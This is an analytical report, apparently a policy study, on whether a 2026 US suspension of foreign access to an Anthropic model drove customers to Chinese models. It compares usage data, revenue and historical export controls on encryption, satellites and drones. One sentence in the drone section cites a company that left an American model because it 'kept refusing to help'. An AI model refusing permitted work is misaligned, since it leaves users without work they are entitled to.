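Z.ai, Rio de Janeiro and Sakana all released models within weeks of the shutdown, and Sakana promised that its model carried no export-control risk. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Z.ai gave its model, GLM-5.2, a permissive licence and promised borderless access, since any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. Palantir, an American defense contractor, published a post advising customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". These were sales pitches, and none included a count of customers who had switched.

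Investors also reacted. In the August letter that Senator Schiff's office published, the senators wrote that the share price of an "entity-listed" Chinese lab, which Americans generally need a licence to supply, had roughly doubled. They did not name the lab or say how long the rise took. Z.ai fits the description, but if the senators meant Z.ai, the strong new model it had just released was another reason for its shares to rise.

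A contract that lets traders bet on Anthropic's share price fell 3.7%, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. Traders had only about $8.6 million staked on it, so a few of them could have moved the price. Four days after the order, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might shift toward homegrown models, but added that Europe had "no real answer". If so, customers who wanted to leave American developers mostly had to choose a Chinese one.

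### What OpenRouter's figures measure

Developers can connect their software to OpenRouter once and then choose among hundreds of models. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts OpenRouter's fee at about 5%. OpenRouter's rankings count tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Each token counts the same, whether the model is expensive or very cheap.

The share of Chinese models depends on which tokens are counted. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* gives the longest series, starting with a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. A company blog, Digital Applied (2026), published a similar figure for April. The July figure in Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) covers the whole platform, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) covers only American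 companies.

| Period | Chinese share | Tokens counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% | All tokens, Chinese open-weight models | Manhattan Institute |
| Peaks in 2025 | Nearly 30% | All tokens, Chinese open-weight models | Manhattan Institute |
| April 2026 | Over 45% | All weekly tokens | Manhattan Institute, Digital Applied |
| First week of July 2026 | 63% | US companies' tokens | eWeek |
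| July 2026 | Over 60% | All tokens | Minevich |

Graylin and Rosenwasser's figure of about 61%, published on 1 July, is poor evidence of what the shutdown did. It covers only "the top models", and it is older than its publication date suggests. Aigazine, a minor news site, gave the same 61% in an undated article describing a usage chart that runs from late 2025 into early 2026, months before the shutdown.

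About three quarters of the rise from 1.2% to 60% had happened by April, and the remaining 15 points came between April and early July. If the share grew steadily over those twelve weeks, only about 4 of those points came after 12 June. The shutdown's effect could be larger if growth sped up in mid-June, but the published figures are too far apart in time to show whether it did.

Weekly figures would help but would not be conclusive. The investor Tunguz finds that token use surges after each model launch as developers test the new model. GLM-5.2 came out on 13 June, so a jump in traffic to Chinese models that week could reflect the launch, the shutdown or both.

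It is also unclear whether American models lost traffic or only market share. Digital Applied's figures imply about 20 trillion weekly tokens in April, of which non-Chinese models handled up to 11 trillion. If the July total was only slightly above 20 trillion, their traffic fell to about 8 trillion. But Asplund writes in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that token volume nearly tripled after March while Chinese open models rose to just over half of the total. In that case, American traffic grew, and much of the Chinese traffic was new work that developers might not have paid an American company to do.

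### Price

Cheap models were gaining traffic well before Washington imposed any restrictions. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that wants more American open-weight models, concludes that Chinese open-weight models "win today largely on price". Any company with servers can host a model whose weights are public, so competition pushes the price close to the cost of computing. Asplund reports that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheaper tokens made up a growing share of its traffic.

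*US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the AI startup Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify have used Chinese models to save money and add features. The article, published the day after the controls ended, discusses these companies alongside the restrictions but does not say that the restrictions caused them to switch.

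Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue because prices differ between models. Suppose a company sends 60 million tokens a day to a Chinese model at 50 cents per million, and 40 million to an American model at $5 per million. The Chinese model handles 60% of the tokens but accounts for $30 of the $230 the company spends each day, or 13%.

Vercel, a platform for software developers, also routes requests to AI models. Open models processed 13% of its text in April and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending in August. Chinese models must have received less than the remaining third or so, because not all open models are Chinese.

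Price competition can hurt American developers even when customers stay. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its previous price in July, and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. These cuts may have kept customers who would otherwise have left. Licensing could have added to the pressure to cut prices, but that pressure would have existed anyway.

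### How well OpenRouter represents businesses

OpenRouter is small compared with the market. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that it had annualized revenue of $140 million in July. If nearly all of that came from a 5% fee, customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through the platform. That would be about 4% of Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year.

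OpenRouter's users are also unusual, because developers choose a router partly to compare prices and switch. Large companies often buy models through a cloud provider they already use. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through its cloud partners. OpenRouter's rankings exclude those sales, as well as any Chinese models that companies run on their own servers. The rankings could therefore understate Chinese use among companies that host models themselves and overstate it among large buyers of hosted models.

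### How American developers fared afterwards

Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini lost users overall. OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Tech.eu had reported more than 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. Alphabet said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. These totals are weak evidence about whether users switched to foreign models, because most of the growth could have come from people who had never heard of the June order, and neither company had a public model withdrawn.

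Anthropic is the better test because it lost its best models. The whole suspension fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%. If users had left for good, the effect should have shown up in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth slowed to 47% that quarter, as revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. Growth also slowed in dollars, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. The second-quarter increase is based on first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion, which is implied by the nine-month and quarterly figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

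Other factors explain some of the slowdown. Anthropic's prospectus attributes a loss of about $600 million between the two quarters to price cuts and discounts. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, still far below 144%. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly in quality with those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions problems with Fable's data-retention terms and claims that customers use less AI in summer. The Pentagon was also leaving, for reasons that predate the June order. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon said in mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

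Revenue might not fall even if some customers left. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus that computing power, rather than demand, limits its growth. A company short of computing power can sell the capacity a departing customer frees up to someone else. The loss would appear later, when the company has spare capacity and fewer customers to use it.

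Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that two revenue figures from about two and a half months apart cannot isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. It adds that customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to come to depend on it. Such brief use makes a large immediate loss unlikely, but it matters less for any customers who left because the precedent made them fear another order.

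Investors did not appear to think the damage was lasting. The day after the June order, Fortune (2026) reported that a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and warned that the order might cool interest in a share sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Before the sale, some investors had pushed for a lower valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* lists their concerns, which included choppy markets and a political backlash against data centers but not export controls. The order could still have had a real cost, because investors might have valued Anthropic even more highly without it.

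### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares in the United States have to describe the main risks to their business. In a draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic warned that measures like the June restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm", including among existing and prospective customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic published the statement on 26 October.

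The draft also warned of "material revenue losses", but Reuters links that warning to events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Reuters reports no estimate of what the June suspension cost. The draft would have been an obvious place for Anthropic to report losing many foreign customers, though the company may have judged the loss too small or too hard to measure.

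*The China Clause* (Zhou 2026) summarizes the public version, in which Anthropic warns that restrictions could recur, last longer or extend to other models. Anthropic also warns that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries may let competitors in less regulated places innovate and expand faster, which is close to the argument that licensing helps foreign developers. But companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over an omission. The warnings are therefore good evidence that Anthropic thinks another order is possible, but weak evidence that it expects one to drive many customers abroad.

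The prospectus is more informative about what a delay could cost. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. A 30-day hold would take up about a sixth of a model's first six months. The developer would lose less than a sixth of the revenue, because customers would keep paying for its older models. But customers may spend less while they wait, even if they never consider a foreign model.

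### Why hosted models are easy to leave

Switching costs are the money, time and quality a customer loses by changing suppliers. They are low for developers who reach models through OpenRouter, because they can change models without rewriting their applications. Sacra notes that DeepSeek's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, which makes it particularly easy to substitute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that this creates an imbalance for Anthropic, which has promised suppliers billions of dollars for computing power while its customers can leave at any time.

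Customers of hosted models can switch to a foreign model within days of a restriction, but they can return just as quickly when it ends, so it is hard to be sure they will stay. Satellite makers and chip buyers have more reason to stay with a new supplier. A satellite maker that designs an American part out of a spacecraft has little reason to put it back until it designs the next one, and a company that fills a data center with another firm's chips will want to use them for years.

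OpenRouter's history suggests that many of its users do not stay with one developer for long. According to Tunguz, MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek, the early leader among open models, in late 2025 and early 2026, and later releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the rankings again. Arcee, an American lab, has also done well recently. Chinese developers as a group can still keep most of the traffic if one of them usually has the best cheap model.

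Companies that run open-weight models on their own servers are harder to move in either direction, because they may have bought hardware and trained the model further on their own data. The Manhattan Institute counts more than 151,000 models that developers have built from Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A developer who goes back to a closed American model loses part of that work. If the June order pushed a few customers to build their own systems on Chinese weights, they are probably the ones who will stay.

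American developers are also trying to make leaving harder. Anthropic sells applications and tools for managing AI agents as well as access to its models. According to Financial Express, more than half of the customers that spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic now use both its developer platform and one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. To switch, a company whose staff use those applications every day has to retrain them as well as change a setting in its software.

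In a poll by the automation company Zapier, cited by ITPro, 47% of 500 American executives thought their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Executives may exaggerate, and much of the disruption would come from the suddenness, so the poll is weak evidence of whether companies could switch suppliers over a few months. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams with plans for losing any supplier "barely noticed" the June shutdown, while everyone else had to scramble.

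Those prepared teams had set up backup models. An unused backup takes little business from American developers, and it can be another American model. But it also makes the next switch easier. A company that has already connected and tested GLM or Kimi can move half its work there in an afternoon, perhaps because of another export order or a lower price.

Many developers now appear to use Chinese models for work where price matters most, and they would probably have done so without the June order. The order may also have prompted some hedging. The available evidence does not support a large or lasting loss of paying customers, though the figures could easily miss a modest one.

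### What a sound test would need

Testing whether the shutdown moved customers to foreign models requires estimating what they would have done without it. The simplest way is to compare affected customers with similar unaffected ones. Suppose foreign companies that used Anthropic's models gave Chinese developers 10% of their AI spending in May and 18% in September, while similar companies that had never used Anthropic went from 10% to 16%. The shutdown would then account for about 2 points of the 8-point rise, and cheaper or better Chinese models for the rest.

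Comparing Anthropic's customers with companies that had never used Anthropic would understate the effect if the news led some of those companies to hedge against American suppliers in general. Researchers could instead compare foreign customers with American ones, since the order was aimed at foreigners. But Americans lost Fable 5 as well, so that comparison would mainly measure the fear of another order aimed at foreigners.

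Researchers would need to measure weekly spending rather than tokens, starting well before 12 June, to separate the effect of the shutdown from the effects of GLM-5.2's launch the next day and the price cuts in July. They would also need to record where customers went, because a move from Anthropic to OpenAI is not a competitive loss for the United States. They would then need to follow the same customers for several months after Fable 5 returned on 1 July to see who came back.

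Anthropic knows which of its customers cut their spending, but not whether they spent the money elsewhere. OpenRouter can see how each account divides its spending among developers, so it could run much of this test on its own users, though they are a small and price-sensitive part of the market. For large companies, researchers would probably have to ask purchasing managers what they changed after June and why, and check the answers against invoices.

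## What encryption, satellite and drone controls did to US firms

Long before anyone restricted an AI model, American firms complained that export controls sent their customers abroad, and enough time has passed to check some of those complaints. Researchers who studied controls on high-technology goods in the 1980s, encryption in the 1990s, and later satellites and armed drones usually found lost business, but had trouble working out how much of it the controls caused.

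### The 1987 estimate

In 1987 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, estimated that export controls had cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. The United States and its allies then coordinated controls on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, but American rules were stricter than most and required licences for many sales to friendly countries, because buyers there might pass the goods on.

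The panel commissioned the estimate from a consulting firm, Quick, Finan & Associates. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, the consultants compared the real 1985 with a hypothetical 1985 in which every CoCom country had the same control system. This baseline was sensible because it left out most of the sales that all the allies would have given up together and focused on what American firms lost by having tighter rules than their competitors.

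Controls meant to weaken the Soviet Union cost American firms $5.9 billion in sales to other non-communist countries, about four times the $1.4 billion in lost sales to communist ones. Paperwork, reduced research spending, denied licences and lost profits at foreign affiliates added about $0.5 billion each. The June letter to Anthropic was similarly broad, covering every foreigner.

The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that the consultants converted the $9.3 billion into 188,000 lost jobs. Including the effects on other businesses, they calculated a total of $17.1 billion.

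The panel admitted that its evidence was thin. Firms did not keep statistics on lost sales, and customers rarely explained why they had chosen another supplier. The controls had run continuously for decades, so the consultants could not compare sales before and after the controls began. Exchange rates and general economic conditions also affected sales. The panel called the figure a first approximation, and it could be too low or too high. In an appendix, the National Academies list several costs that the consultants left out, including lost sales of anything other than manufactured goods.

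The panel also surveyed 170 firms. Over the previous year, 52% had lost sales primarily because of export controls, and 38% had customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier to avoid the controls. Customers can say this without acting on it, and the survey did not track how many switched.

Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, dismissed the panel as "largely interested parties" because its members included officers of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. The panel also included a former defense secretary and a former director of the National Security Agency. Another Pentagon official, Stephen Bryen, argued that weaker controls would give the Soviets direct access to American technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987).

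The Pentagon's own estimate of the benefits was no firmer. In 1985 it calculated that the Soviet Union would have saved $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year if the US government had approved a sample of rejected licence applications. The calculation did not account for whether the Soviets could have got the same technology elsewhere. The panel doubted the numbers but still found a compelling justification for some controls.

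A lost sale costs the country less than its price, because the workers and factories that would have made the product can make something else. In *Export Controls*, a report for Congress, Elwell (2000) used studies of other trade restrictions to estimate that the national loss is about 5% to 35% of the lost sales. On the panel's $7.3 billion of lost sales, that would be roughly $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. Slower innovation could add to the loss, but Elwell found the evidence for that uncertain. Lost sales are still the better measure of how much business US firms lost to foreign rivals, as long as the customers bought from those rivals instead of going without.

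### Two firms in the same embargo

In Europe, the panel heard repeatedly that companies were switching to non-American suppliers. The Los Angeles Times quotes the panel's explanation that the extra cost and delay mattered less than the belief that the United States was "not a reliable supplier". Washington had encouraged that belief by trying to control oil and gas equipment over its allies' strong objections.

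Caterpillar could not regain its Soviet business after that embargo ended later the same year, while General Electric recovered its West European customers, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). Caterpillar had a contract to supply the Soviet Union with 200 pipelayers worth about $100 million. Its share of the Soviet market fell from 85% in 1978 to about 15% in 1984, and the Japanese company Komatsu took most of the difference while Caterpillar waited for licences. Italian and West German firms that made equipment under General Electric's licence, however, then looked for European suppliers or began developing their own.

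Caterpillar's customer was a single government that the United States was deliberately punishing, and Komatsu could supply a comparable machine. General Electric's customers were allied firms caught up in someone else's dispute. They came back, but some prepared for another embargo. Anthropic's foreign customers were more like General Electric's, and the little evidence about them also suggests more hedging than leaving.

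### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The United States controlled exports by key length. In the 1990s the export versions of some American web browsers used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. Just before the rules changed in 1999, firms could export products with 56-bit keys after a one-time review. That allowed about 65,000 times as many possibilities, but the strongest foreign products used 128 bits or more.

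American firms could sell encryption of any strength at home, but most did not want to build two versions of a product. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration relied on this reluctance to influence what Americans could buy. Its export rules favored products with "key recovery", which would let someone other than the user obtain the key. A control on foreigners therefore affected Americans too, as happened again in June 2026.

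In 1996 the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American companies still dominated the market for encryption software, according to *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). They also found that customers could not judge how strong a product was, so some chose foreign ones whose labels promised more. Also in 1996, a National Research Council committee recommended allowing exports of the 56-bit encryption standard. It wanted the government to relax the controls progressively, though not eliminate them, because it thought widespread use of encryption was inevitable and on balance good.

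The best example of displacement is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, which a committee advising the Commerce Department described in 1998. Brokat got into Internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within four years it had half of the European market and enough American customers to justify a 20-person office in the United States. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, so by restricting one small component, the United States had helped a foreign company win contracts for the whole product. The committee warned that this foreshadowed a weaker American position in electronic commerce generally.

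Hoffman and colleagues, at George Washington University, tried to count the foreign competitors to US encryption firms. They posted requests for information on specialist mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web. They found 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, 149 more than in an earlier version of the survey in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits. A laboratory that took part in the research had obtained some of the foreign products over the years, and the team judged them comparable in quality, on average, to American ones. Some foreign firms suggested on their websites that American products came with red tape and weak encryption.

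The survey was good evidence that foreign products were available, but not that they were displacing American ones. It counted products and not sales, so a program with ten customers counted as much as one with ten million. American firms also still made more products than foreign firms, as the December 1997 survey had listed 963 American products and 656 foreign ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that lobbied for looser controls, paid for part of the work, and an American security software company owned the laboratory.

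Some foreign success had little to do with the controls. Check Point, an Israeli company that led the world market for firewalls in 1997, earned 45% of its early 1999 revenue in the United States, where American rivals could legally sell strong encryption.

### What happened to the encryption forecasts

In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that the encryption controls would cost the United States at least $35 billion over five years. The forecast's lead author called it the first systematic calculation from outside the industry (Gillogly 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). The upper estimate was $96 billion, or $140 billion if the government also required a system for storing spare keys (McCullagh 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*).

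Forecasts like this often assume how much exports will fall, which is the point in dispute. In a later forecast about controls on emerging technologies, the think tank ITIF (2019) predicted that American firms would lose $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in export sales over five years. It got this range by assuming that exports would fall by 5%, 10% or 20%, so the top figure is four times the bottom one.

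Nobody can check the 1998 forecast directly, because the government changed the policy 17 months later. In September 1999 it announced that firms could export encryption of any key length after a technical review, and it put the change into regulations in January 2000. George Washington University says that the 1999 survey "arguably" contributed to the change. The industry's later success would look much the same whether the change prevented most of the forecast loss or the forecast was too high.

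The broader warning about electronic commerce did not come true. American companies came to dominate web browsers, operating systems and online retail, all of which depend on encryption. They lost some business in niches such as European banking software because of years of export limits, but they kept their lead. This is weak evidence about what would have happened if the limits had stayed until 2010, when far more of the economy was online.

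Foreign firms also kept making encryption products after the American limits ended. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce noted that a growing number of countries could produce sophisticated encryption. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found products for sale or free download all over the world. The controls gave foreign firms a selling point, but many would have entered the market without it.

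Open-weight models resemble 1990s encryption more than hosted models do. Encryption algorithms were public then, so a small firm in Estonia could write a program as hard to break as an American one. Matching a hosted frontier model takes far more money and computing power. Further improvement also matters more in AI, because a better model can do more kinds of work, while customers gain little from stronger encryption once nobody can break what they have.

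### Satellites

In 1996 the government moved export control of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department's looser system. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped the Chinese find out why. Congress responded by putting satellites and their components back on the munitions list, the State Department's list of military goods, from March 1999, where they stayed until 2014. Under the department's arms rules, known as ITAR, a company needed approval even for technical discussions with a foreign customer.

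The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) examines the results using a BIS survey of the industry. It gives the US share of the market by three measures.

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
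| The same, in geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The American share of revenue fell the most, by 21 points, but the share of geosynchronous satellites, which fell by 10 points, is a fairer measure. In the late 1990s American firms built most of the satellites for several large low-orbit networks, such as Iridium and Globalstar. Orders stopped when those networks were complete, which would have reduced the American share under any export rules. Geosynchronous satellites, which stay above one region of the Earth, are a steadier business.

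Even that fall is hard to attribute to ITAR. Satellites are launched several years after they are ordered, so customers had ordered many of the 1999–2001 launches under the old rules, yet the American share had already dropped by 6 points. American firms had also built their lead largely while the State Department was in charge of export licensing. The stricter rules may have done more damage after 1999 because European firms had become better competitors.

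European firms had other advantages. Their governments invested directly in commercial satellite making, while American support came indirectly through military and civil contracts. Some customers preferred to buy European, and some cited price as a reason. The dollar was strong around 2000, which made American satellites expensive abroad, but it fell sharply against the euro from 2002. World revenue from satellite manufacturing was roughly flat, so European firms mostly grew by taking business from American ones.

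BIS surveyed 274 companies about their losses, and 202 replied. They reported losing $2.35 billion in sales to ITAR licensing from 2003 to 2006, or about $590 million a year. The study puts this at about 1% of the industry's revenue, but most of that revenue came from American customers. The reported losses equal about a sixth of foreign sales, which were about $14 billion over the four years.

The State Department denied only about 1% of applications, and the study attributes the losses mainly to delay. The average time to approve a technical assistance agreement, which a company needed before it could discuss a bid in detail, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Yet reported losses fell over the same period, from $712 million to $511 million a year, when they should have risen if delay was the main cause. Perhaps some customers had stopped asking American firms for bids. The survey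 would have missed those losses because it did not count lost market opportunities.

The Aerospace Industries Association put the loss from the controls at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). Blaming the controls for the whole fall in American firms' market share gives a similar figure. World revenue from satellite manufacturing averaged about $10.2 billion a year in 2002–2006, so American firms would have earned about $2.2 billion a year more if they had kept their 63% share. The losses that firms reported to BIS are about a quarter of that, and they include services as well as satellites. The true cost of the controls probably lies between the reported losses and the higher estimates.

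### Satellites without American parts

ITAR also applied to American components inside a foreign satellite, so a European manufacturer that wanted to avoid US licensing had to remove them all. Some did, and advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free". Over a third of the companies in the BIS survey said this had affected them. Some said the European Space Agency had told European firms to find non-American suppliers and had paid for competing products. In one reported case, engineers redesigned a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, to replace its American components with French ones.

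The rules hurt the small American suppliers of such components most. Complying with export controls cost the smallest firms in the survey 6% to 8% of their foreign sales, compared with about 1% for the large manufacturers. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business*, the think tank CSIS also found that smaller suppliers suffered most, because they used export sales to help pay for research and development.

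A company that builds its product on a hosted American model is in a similar position to a European satellite maker that uses American parts, since Washington can disable part of its product. Sakana advertises its AI much as European firms advertised "ITAR-free" satellites. But those firms removed American parts after years of licensing delays, and it is much easier to switch back to a hosted model than to put an American part back into a satellite.

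### Armed drones

Armed drones are the best test of whether buyers move to sellers with weaker conditions. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987. Its members agree that in most circumstances they will not export missiles and drones that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometers. Those limits covered the best American armed drones.

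Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a reprint of a 2020 article by the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, reports that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011. From 2011 to 2019, 18 more countries obtained them, 11 of which bought from China. The United States exported armed drones only to France. China was not a formal member of the regime, and said that the drones it exported fell just below its limits.

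China also placed fewer conditions on its customers. Under a 2015 US policy, buyers of American military drones had to follow international humanitarian and human rights law and could not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could enforce these conditions by cutting off spare parts and ammunition. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, said it was an advantage that China did not "make demands" about its buyers' internal policies.

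Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, used data on countries from 1994 to 2019 to test whether China's entry into the market changed who got armed drones. From 1994 to 2010, a country's form of government made no significant difference to whether it pursued or obtained them. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to do both, which the researchers attribute to China's entry. Their 2020 article estimates the difference in that period at more than eightfold. They also found that governments seeking status were more likely to pursue the weapons, so security threats and supply do not fully explain demand.

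The timing supports their explanation, but other things also changed around 2011. For example, American strikes had shown governments what armed drones could do. Publicity alone would not explain why the increase was concentrated among non-democracies, but a new seller who asked few questions would.

Nine of the eleven countries that bought armed drones from China were not democracies, and Washington might have refused some of them even under much looser rules, so the controls did not necessarily cost American firms all of those sales. But some buyers were American partners. *The Drone Dealer* (Binder 2021) names Iraq, Egypt and Saudi Arabia among China's customers and quotes the researcher Justin Bronk, who said that countries wanting armed drones "only had one choice: China". Bronk's claim is exaggerated, since seven of the eighteen new owners did not buy from China, and *Proliferated Drones*,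 from the American security think tank CNAS, lists Israel as another seller.

China's drones did not have to match the best American ones. The Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) finds that China's Wing Loong 2 and 3 are faster and can carry more than the Predator, an older American drone. The market was also fairly small. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a count by SIPRI, an institute that tracks arms sales, of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries over a decade.

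CNAS concludes that American limits did not significantly slow the spread of drones. However, only three countries had armed drones until China began to export them, so restraint may have worked while the few governments able to build them were all cautious about selling. The limits also kept the United States from supplying weapons that some buyers would have used against their own people, even if those buyers got Chinese drones instead.

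In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the regime to sell slower drones, including the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, more freely. It then approved sales to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. By 2025 Turkey was the largest exporter. India's World summarizes a study that found that the United States still sells overwhelmingly to NATO allies, while China and Turkey combine drones with other military systems, training and joint production. A buyer of such a package has more reason to stay with its supplier.

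The drone case makes premise 4 more plausible, because many of the countries that turned to China would have found American conditions awkward. Some AI customers are similar, such as the company in the senators' letter that switched to a Chinese model when an American one kept refusing to help. But price explains most of the known switching, and customers who want a model with no conditions can download open weights whether or not Washington licenses hosted models.

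### When buyers moved abroad

Displacement was more likely in some of these markets than others. The table compares them with hosted AI models in June 2026.

| Product | Foreign sellers | Substitute | Length of the control | Role of other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelayers for the Soviet Union | One main rival, in Japan | Close | Months of embargo, years of slow licensing | Allies opposed the embargo |
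| Encryption | Hundreds | Close | Most of the 1990s | Other producers had controls, often looser |
| Satellites | A few, mainly European | Close | 15 years | Allies had looser rules and supported rivals |
| Armed drones | China, Israel and later Turkey | Good enough | About a decade | China was outside the regime |
| Hosted AI models | A few, mainly Chinese | Close for some general work, none for the most advanced hacking | 18 days | No joint control |

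A country can enforce an export control alone only if nobody else makes the product. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* reports that Lew Allen, the former general who chaired the 1987 panel, said "the U.S. alone can control very few items" and gave supercomputers as one of the exceptions. Few foreign developers can build a strong AI model, which favors control, but a single open-weight release can make a model as widely available as many sellers could.

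A substitute does not have to be as good as the American product if buyers cannot get the American one. The drone buyers accepted something adequate, and German banks only needed encryption that was strong enough. This suggests that foreign models would replace American ones more in everyday uses than in the hacking that worried officials. Fable 5's customers could also turn to other American models, whereas a European bank in 1996 faced the same key limits from every American supplier. A rule for the whole AI industry would therefore be much more likely than the June control to push customers abroad.

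Controls that last for years give rivals time to improve and customers time to redesign their products. The 1987 panel described an American company that waited 910 days for the government to approve a licence to sell a $450,000 laboratory instrument to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. In the meantime, a German competitor sold several similar instruments to Soviet-bloc customers. American firms had pioneered the technology, but by then German and Japanese companies held two-thirds of the world market. The June control on Fable 5 was far shorter, but AI models go out of date much faster than laboratory instruments, so a delay of a few months could do damage that took years in these older markets.

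A short control could also have a lasting effect if customers expected another. General Electric's licensees began looking for other suppliers after the embargo had ended, and European firms stopped using American satellite parts partly because nobody knew when the rules would ease. The AI equivalent would be a series of unexplained withdrawals, but only one had occurred by early December 2026.

When allies join an export control, buyers lose the nearest alternatives to US products. CoCom achieved this only in part, and Elwell points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in the 1990s, lets members differ more widely in what they control. In the 1980s, Japan's trade ministry usually answered applications for sales to friendly countries within two or three days. The US average was 27 days according to the Commerce Department and 54 according to exporters.

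Allied participation would do less to prevent displacement in AI than in satellites, because the main foreign alternatives to US hosted models, like those to US drones, are Chinese. Exempting allied customers might do more. Four-fifths of the lost sales in the 1987 estimate were to friendly countries, and in June Commerce could have required licences only for users in the countries it was worried about. However, users can disguise their location.

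## What chip controls did to US firms and Chinese developers

The United States restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in May 2019, and in October 2022 it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to all of China. Opponents of licensing say these controls cost American firms their customers and pushed China to make its own chips. Supporters say the controls kept Chinese AI behind. Both could be right, since a control can reduce American sales, slow Chinese developers and encourage Chinese chip makers at the same time.

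### What American suppliers lost

The best evidence on cost comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organizations to three restricted lists, the best known of which is the Entity List. They then used a database of business relationships to find the American firms that sold to those organizations.

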